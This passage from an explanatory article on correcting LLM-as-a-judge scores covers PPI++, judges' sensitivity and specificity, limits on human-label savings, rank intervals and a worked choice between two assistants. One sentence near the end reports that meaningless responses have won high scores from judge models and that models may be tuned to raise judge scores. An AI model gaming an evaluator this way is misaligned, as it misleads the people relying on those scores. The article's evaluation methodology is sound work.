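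λ gets smaller as the judge's verdicts become less helpful for predicting people's verdicts. If the judge's verdicts don't help at all, λ is 0 and the estimate is the average of the people's verdicts. For B, the best λ is about 0.44, and the estimate is 0.70 + 0.44 × (0.715 − 0.73), or 69.3%.

| Method | B's pass rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 72.0% | ±5.1, ignoring bias |
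| People's 100 grades alone | 70.0% | ±9.0 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 67.6% | ±15.2 |
| Prediction-powered, original form | 68.5% | ±9.8 |
| Prediction-powered, judge's average over all replies | 69.0% | ±8.1 |
| PPI++ | 69.3% | ±7.7 |

The only method that does not account for the judge's bias gives the narrowest interval. Among the other methods, PPI++ gives the narrowest, but it is only modestly narrower than the interval from the human grades alone.

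When a judge gives scores instead of pass/fail verdicts, van der Laan and van der Laan recommend converting the scores to pass rates first. For example, if people pass 60% of the replies in the labelled sample that the judge scores 4 out of 5, each 4 counts as 0.6. Their free Python package, `ppi_aipw`, includes this step.

### The methods on real votes

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena. They took three pairs of models, each with Claude Opus 4 on one side and between 414 and 494 votes. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same responses. The researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample, estimated Claude's win rate, and repeated this 1,000 times. The intervals were meant to contain the true win rate 90% of the time:

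| Method | How often the interval contained the true win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the pair and judge | Not comparable |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |
| Prediction-powered, original form | Slightly over 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 0.27–0.30 |

An interval 0.76 wide barely narrows down a win rate. These judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity that added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than guessing. The correction therefore divided by a number between 0.14 and 0.46, which widened the interval.

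PPI++ was clearly the best of the corrections, but it may not have reduced the number of human votes needed. A simple 90% interval computed from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals.

One advantage of the sensitivity and specificity correction is that it still works when the calibration set contains a different share of good replies from the full set, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Suppose the team had deliberately made half of B's calibration replies bad, to learn more about the judge's mistakes. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the average human-minus-judge difference would be −0.10, and prediction-powered inference would put B at 62% instead of 70%. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give 70%, because it measures the judge's errors on good and bad replies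 separately.

### When the judge's errors differ between candidates

Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every candidate would save labels, but with the specificities in the team's example it would make the comparison worse. If the team used the average specificity of 0.75 for both assistants, A's corrected rate would be 67.7% and B's 72.3%. B's false lead would grow from 3 points to 4.6 because the formula divides it by 0.65.

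Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how far this can go. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam with known answers. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate. The table gives the estimated lead for Gemma 3, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
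|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared sensitivity and specificity | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate sensitivity and specificity | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The shared correction ranked the wrong model first, by a wider margin than the uncorrected scores, and its intervals excluded zero. PPI++ ranked the correct model first but greatly overstated its lead.

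Fiedler suggests calculating J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, for each candidate before trusting any correction. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma 3's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so this check would have revealed the problem in advance. A shared correction can still be wrong when J is similar for both candidates. On mathematics, the 95% interval for the difference in J included zero with both judges, and the models were only 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

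A judge's error rates can differ between models even when it isn't told which model it is grading. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges that graded records of web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. A model that takes more steps would therefore get less credit for the same successes.

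Their test used simulated data for four agents. Correcting all four agents' scores with one pair of error rates never recovered the right ranking in 250 simulations, and the bias reached 24.5 points for one agent. When people instead checked a random sample of each agent's runs, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

The team can sample some runs at a higher rate than others, as long as it knows each run's chance of selection and weights the run by the inverse of that chance. On the booking prompts, people reviewed all 100 runs on which the code and the judge disagreed, and 100 of the other 1,500. Each of those 1,500 had a 1 in 15 chance of selection, so each one reviewed should count 15 times. Without the weights, the disagreements would count for half of the estimate, though they are only a sixteenth of all runs.

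### How many human labels a judge can save

For pass/fail verdicts, there is a limit to how much any unbiased correction can gain from a judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that it depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true grades:

largest possible gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

In B's labelled sample, ρ² is about 0.40. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, 100 human labels could give at most the precision of 167 human labels alone. With the team's 200 extra verdicts, they give the precision of about 137.

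The best-known result in the paper is that a judge no better than the candidate can at most halve the number of human labels needed. It rests on these assumptions:

- The true grade and the judge's verdict are both binary, such as pass or fail.
- The labelled responses and the extra judged responses are independent random samples from the same population.
- The method is unbiased and uses only the grades and verdicts, with no information about the individual prompts.
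- The judge agrees with the true grade at least half the time, but no more often than the candidate's responses are good.

Under the last assumption, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the gain can't exceed 2. The assumption makes most sense when grading a response is about as hard as writing one.

The limit of 2 doesn't apply to the team, because their judge is right on 85% of B's replies while B passes only 70%. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to such cases. The team's judge makes half as many mistakes as B, so it could reduce the labels needed to a quarter at best. The actual correlation allows a much smaller reduction. If B's pass rate rose to 90% and the judge stayed the same, the limit of 2 would apply.

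In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible gain stayed below 2 except when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The gain can be larger when grading is much easier than the task, or when plenty of data is available to train a specialised judge. Sampling separately from easy and hard prompts can also help, though it rarely raised the gain above 2 for the best models.

Human labels are still needed when a judge has high agreement with people. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of responses could overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. Without further information, its ranking of two models is certain to be right only if their scores differ by more than 30 points.

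### Rank intervals

A leaderboard can also show the uncertainty in each model's rank. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, do this with a method called PP-Rank:

1. Estimate every model's Bradley–Terry strength from human votes, and use a judge's predictions on other prompts to make the estimates more precise.
2. Calculate an interval for the difference between every pair of models, wide enough that all the intervals are likely to be right at once.
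3. Count one model as better than another only if the interval for their difference excludes zero.
4. Set each model's best possible rank to 1 plus the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst possible rank to the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse.

If two of ten models are clearly better than B and five are clearly worse, B's rank is somewhere from 3 to 5.

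Many leaderboards show visitors the top models more often, so comparisons involving those models would have too much influence if every vote counted equally. PP-Rank also corrects for this, by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that the website would show that pair.

The researchers tested PP-Rank on ten models with 10,000 votes and judge predictions on another 30,000 prompts. A separate model simulated the human votes, so the gains with real people could differ. PP-Rank identified the best model with the required confidence in 74% of trials, compared with 52% using the same votes without the judge. For at least one pair of models, intervals based on the judge alone never contained the true difference.

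The average rank interval narrowed only from 2.07 to 1.87 ranks. Intervals on real leaderboards can be much wider. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard had a rank interval of 1 to 29.

Some methods rank or rate a new model using results from earlier ones. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) combines a few human comparisons with verdicts from several biased judges to get a rank interval for the new model. Kargi and Salinas's method needs no human votes on the new model. It uses the gaps between judge-based and human-based ratings of earlier models to set an interval around the new model's rating. This works only if the judge's errors on the new model are similar to its errors on the earlier ones, which may not be true if the new model writes in an unfamiliar style.

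### What to report

Fiedler recommends stating whether and how scores are corrected, whether candidates shared a calibration set, how large it was, and what the intervals cover. Reports should also include the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with their own intervals, and comparisons should include the difference in J.

The difference in J between the two assistants needs an interval. Suppose the judge's sensitivity was 90% and its specificity 80% in A's labelled sample. J is then 0.70 on A and 0.61 on B, and the 95% interval for B's J minus A's runs from −0.32 to +0.15. The interval includes zero, but it also includes −0.10, the gap that produced B's false lead in the first example, so the team should correct each assistant's score using that assistant's own labels.

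The report should also say how the team decided when to stop grading. If the team recalculates an ordinary interval after every grade and stops when the result looks decisive, the interval is no longer reliable. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues with up to 3,000 runs, intervals checked after every run contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of trials. To avoid this problem, the team can fix the number of grades in advance or use a confidence sequence, which is a wider interval designed for repeated checks.

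Errors by the human graders also affect the judge's measured error rate. If people mislabel five of 100 replies, even a perfect judge appears to make five mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for this when the human error rates are known, but the team doesn't know them and should say so.

Its report on the written replies might read:

The judge passed 69.0% of A's 300 replies and 72.0% of B's. Three people also graded 100 replies from each assistant, on prompts chosen at random before grading began. The judge's sensitivity against their majority verdict was 90% on A and 91% on B, and its specificity was 80% on A and 70% on B. Correcting each assistant's pass rate with PPI++ and its own human labels gives 70.0% for A (95% interval 62.6–77.4%) and 69.3% for B (61.7–77.0%). The intervals include uncertainty from the choice of prompts and labelled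 replies, but not from changes between judge runs or mistakes that the human graders shared.

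## Deciding whether one model ranks above another

After correction, A passes 70.0% of the writing prompts and B passes 69.3%, which is too close to rank them. But when the judge compared their responses in pairs, it picked B in 270 and A in 230. Before relying on such a lead, the team needs to know how often judges rank models correctly, especially when the models are close.

### Rankings tested against known answers

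The strongest evidence for judge rankings comes from Remeli and Hardt's *Correct Looks Better* (2026). They took five benchmarks with known answers, removed the options from multiple-choice questions, and had models reply in free text. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared pairs of replies without seeing the correct answer and picked the one it was more confident in. Remeli and Hardt fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the models' true accuracy.

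| Benchmark | Models | Pairs of models in the wrong order | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (exam questions) | 12 | 4 of 66 | 6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 26 of 351 | 7.4% |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 13 | 6 of 78 | 7.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 10 | 4 of 45 | 8.9% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 11 of 55 | 20% |

A random ranking would get about half the pairs wrong. The SimpleQA result is worse than the others but still surprising, because gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of those questions. When it marked each answer right or wrong instead of comparing two answers, it put 38.2% of the pairs in the wrong order. Comparing answers doesn't work well for every weak judge, though. With phi-4 as the judge, about 42% of pairs in the SimpleQA ranking were in the wrong order, little better than chance.

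Remeli and Hardt also adjusted the rankings for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family. The adjustments helped slightly on some benchmarks but changed little overall. This is reassuring because in more than half of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on some basis other than correctness.

Part of that other basis was echo, a fault in which a model gives its answer and then keeps going, repeating itself or inventing new questions. Adding echo to the first of two equally correct (or equally wrong) answers cut that answer's chance of winning from 65% to 29%. Weak models echo more, with rates on BBH ranging from zero for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, so penalising echo helped the judge rank models by accuracy. Penalising echo wouldn't help rank A and B, because both stop once they have answered.

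### What happens when the models are close

Remeli and Hardt kept only models that differed by at least one percentage point in accuracy. To check whether this had made the results look better, they added the excluded models back on GSM8K, which raised the number of models from 27 to 41. The share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order rose only from about 7.4% to 9%.

This check provides little evidence about how well the judge ranks close models, because 41 models make 820 pairs and very few of those are close. If 30 pairs had models within a point of each other and the judge ordered them at random, that would add about 15 wrong pairs, or less than 2% of the total. The small rise could therefore occur even if the judge can't separate close models at all.

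The accuracy ranking is uncertain at that scale too. GPQA Diamond had 126 questions in this test, so one point is about one question.

*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues) found that every judge tested had a low correlation with human judgements when the models being compared performed similarly. The team is also comparing models that perform similarly.

Every task in Remeli and Hardt's study also had a correct answer, and they leave open whether the result extends to tasks without one. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* gives a partial answer. It had five judges compare responses in 4,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with a human vote, and ranked nine models:

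| Judge | Pairs of models ordered differently from the human ranking |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 of 36 |

The best two judges did about as well as gpt-oss-20b did on questions with known answers, and the worst was close to guessing. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its result. The votes record what users liked, so they can't show whether the two larger Claude models were wrong or stricter than the voters.

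More verdicts didn't help a judge that disagreed with the voters. The voters had a clear preference in 23 pairs of models. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku reliably reached the voters' conclusion on 22 of them. Luna failed to reach it on 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

Requiring Haiku and Luna to reach the same clear conclusion removed most of Luna's mistakes but left 15 of the 23 pairs undecided. They agreed on the other eight, and seven of those conclusions matched the voters'. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one that both got wrong, so agreement between judges doesn't prove that a ranking is right.

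### Why judges agree on models but not on responses

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three judges scored 32 models on 100 writing tasks, with the models run at 11 randomness settings. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their scores for single responses correlated at only 0.72.

Other studies have found the same pattern. Xu and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 between judges on ComplexIF, although kappa on single requirements was only about 0.5 to 0.65. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of magistrate-level legal work, the agreement between four judges' rankings was 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings.

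Averaging accounts for much of the gap. Suppose each judge's score for a response is the true quality plus a random error, and the errors of two judges are unrelated. The correlation between the two judges' average scores for the models is then:

correlation = V / (V + E / n)

The correlation between judges is V / (V + E/n), where V is the variance of the models' true averages, E is the variance of a judge's error on one response, and n is the number of responses per model. If a judge's error is typically about one point on a ten-point scale, E is about 1. With 100 responses per model and a standard deviation of two points among the models' true averages, the correlation is 4 / (4 + 0.01), or 0.998. If the standard deviation is only 0.1 points, the correlation is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01), or 0.5.

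The 32 models included eight base models, and their average scores ranged widely, from 1.22 to 7.77. A rank correlation of 0.99 over such a wide range is almost no evidence that the judges could rank A and B.

The formula also leaves out errors that two judges share, which raise agreement without making either judge more accurate. In an example from Song and colleagues, all three judges scored an investor pitch for a tutoring company in China above 9 out of 10, and none accounted for a 2021 policy that had banned that kind of business. When the judges had to generate background knowledge on the subject before scoring, GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 6.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave it 9.9.

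Song and colleagues conclude that much of the judges' original agreement came from shared reactions to polish and confident tone. Their main evidence is that agreement fell when judges drew on their own knowledge, but in that test each judge also wrote its own rubric. Using different rubrics should lower agreement, whatever caused it originally. In another test, on two models' responses, average correlations were 0.22 and 0.25 with separate rubrics, and rose to 0.54 and 0.70 when the judges were given the same five headings. The study had no human grades, so it can't show which scores were more accurate.

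### Are the verdicts mostly noise?

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues make a stronger criticism in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025). They had four judges compare responses to Arena-Hard-Auto's 500 prompts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. They developed two measures of whether the results made sense.

The first, schematic adherence, is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that a regression can predict from the judge's own five criterion scores. If the overall verdict were always a fixed weighted average of the five, the share would be 100%. The regression left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning.

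The second, psychometric validity, is based on the design of tests for people. For each criterion, it gives half the weight to how consistent scores are across prompts and half to how distinct they are from scores on the other criteria, then subtracts a penalty for missing scores. The judges were mostly consistent, but they hardly separated the criteria, with correlations above 0.93 between most pairs.

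Feuer and colleagues infer that rankings from such benchmarks can be largely noise. That would follow if the unexplained part of each verdict were random and didn't average out, but neither condition is certain to hold.

A judge with no randomness could give an overall verdict equal to its correctness score on half of the prompts and its style score on the other half. If the two scores are unrelated, a regression with one set of weights would leave 50% of the variation in its verdicts unexplained. The judging prompt in this study encouraged such behaviour by telling judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for the task.

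Changing weights can't be the whole explanation if the criteria are nearly identical. With a correlation of 0.93 between correctness and style, the same judge would leave only 3.5% unexplained. If the reported correlations hold for single responses, something else also affected the worst judges' verdicts. If the correlations instead describe the models' average scores, they are weaker evidence against the judges. One set of models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and even a perfect judge would rate GPT-4 higher on nearly every criterion.

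Unreadable output may have contributed too. DeepSeek-R1-32B gave no readable score for 13% to 17% of judgements in the settings that produced its worst results, and the program recorded those judgements as "no preference".

Random errors shrink when verdicts are averaged. If each verdict on the five-point scale had a random error of one point, two models' averages over 500 prompts would be clearly different once they were about 0.12 points apart. This fits Feuer and colleagues' own check, in which scoring one criterion at a time changed the models' scores a great deal but left the models' order largely the same.

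They also argue that Elo-style ratings hide the uncertainty, because the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in ratings and a more flexible formula explained all of it. But the flexible formula has 21 coefficients and no set had more than 12 models, so it could fit any set's ratings perfectly, however the judge had behaved.

A team couldn't use these criterion scores to say that one model is more concise and another more correct, because the judges barely distinguished conciseness from correctness. If the unexplained part is a consistent bias, such as one toward bullet points, adding more prompts won't remove it. The team's own pass rate avoids the first measure's problem because a program combines the judge's four answers and the judge never gives an overall verdict.

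### How few comparisons can decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of comparisons whose removal would change which model ranks first. Its program estimates how much each comparison affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential comparisons, and refits the Bradley–Terry model to confirm the change.

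| Data | Who judged | Comparisons removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Judge model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | Judge model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two human votes from Chatbot Arena moved one GPT-4 version ahead of another. In those votes, it had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Overall, rankings from judge models were no more fragile than rankings from people.

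These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied, which an interval for the difference between them should also show.

The share of comparisons that must be removed to reverse a ranking is also a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. Reversing B's lead of 270 to 230 would require removing 41 of its wins, or 8% of the comparisons. That share is thousands of times larger than the one for the lead on Chatbot Arena, yet the 95% interval for B's win rate still includes 50%. With 5,000 prompts and the same win rate, the share would still be 8%, but the interval would exclude 50%. The team can use the method to find influential comparisons to read, but it should use the interval to decide whether B leads.

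Researchers have also used a meaningless response to get high scores from judge models, so a ranking is less trustworthy if a developer may have tuned a model to raise its scores from that judge.

### Two tied models, 17 points apart

A ranking that is accurate for the tasks it was based on may not hold for others. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which compares six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

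The previous versions had shown the reverse. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra had a record score in mathematics, while Fable was three points ahead in software engineering. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that both scored 65% on Epoch's hand-graded work tasks. A two-point gap on the index therefore went with equal hand grades, while a near tie on the index went with a 17-point gap in hand grades.

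This result suggests that a ranking on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. It doesn't test judge models, because the index combines benchmark results. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. The 17 points come from one employer's tasks and may not hold elsewhere either. None of the six models, including the highest-ranked, met the employee standard.

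### The decision on A and B

The team chose its prompts from its customers' requests, which avoids the worst of that problem. Because it is comparing only two assistants, its rankings also can't form a cycle. The team has three results to consider.

**Written replies.** B's corrected pass rate is 0.7 points below A's. If the team treats the two estimates as independent, the 95% interval for B's rate minus A's runs from −11 to +10 points. (Both assistants answered the same prompts, so a calculation on the paired results would probably give a narrower interval.)

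The team can't rank the assistants or call them equal on this result, because a gap of ten points in either direction would fit the data. To reduce the margin of error to three points, the team would need about 12 times as much data, or roughly 3,750 prompts and 1,250 human-graded replies from each assistant.

**Preferences between messages.** Over all 500 prompts, B's win rate of 54% isn't clearly above 50%. Suppose the judge preferred B's reply on 180 of the 300 writing prompts, or 60%, with an interval of 54% to 66%. That interval is entirely above 50%, but it may not be enough to conclude that B writes better.

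But this judge chose bulleted replies far more often than people did when the content was the same, and B uses more bullets. Suppose the team converts all 600 replies to plain text and repeats the comparison in both orders. B's win rate falls to 52%, and with a second judge, unrelated to either assistant, it is 49%, so most of B's lead came from layout. The team has no human comparisons of these pairs, so it should not claim to know which assistant's messages guests would prefer.

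**Bookings.** Code decides these results, so a judge's taste can't affect them. Suppose that after the team fixes its state check and rescores all 1,600 runs, the results are as follows:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 664 of 800 (83.0%) | 601 of 800 (75.1%) |
| Prompts with four successes in four runs | 132 of 200 (66%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |

A leads by 7.9 points. Because the four runs of one prompt aren't independent, the team subtracts B's success rate from A's on each prompt and calculates the interval from those 200 differences, not from 800 separate results for each assistant. If the standard deviation of the differences is 0.36, the margin is 1.96 × 0.36 / √200, or 5.0 points, and the interval runs from 2.9 to 12.9.

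The team has looked at three results, which makes it more likely that at least one shows a false lead by chance. Dividing the usual 5% risk of error by three corrects for this and widens the interval to about 2 to 14 points, which still excludes zero.

The state check may also still contain mistakes. Reviewers checked 100 of the 1,500 runs on which the code and the judge agreed and found two errors, which suggests about 30 in all 1,500. If all 30 favoured A, its lead would shrink from 63 runs to 33 and would no longer be clear. If one of the two errors favoured A and the other favoured B, there would be no sign of such a bias, but two errors are too few to rule it out. Reviewers should therefore check another few hundred of those runs before the company signs a contract.

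If that review finds no tilt, the company has a reason to choose A, provided it can live with a failed booking in about one run in six. The claim it may make is narrower than "A is the better model":

> We ran both assistants four times on 200 booking requests like those our customers send. Assistant A completed 83.0% of the runs correctly and assistant B completed 75.1%, a difference of 7.9 points (95% interval 2.9 to 12.9). On 300 requests for a written reply, we found no clear difference in how often they met every requirement, but we could not rule out a gap of about ten points either way. We did not establish which assistant's messages guests prefer. These results apply to the versions and settings we tested.
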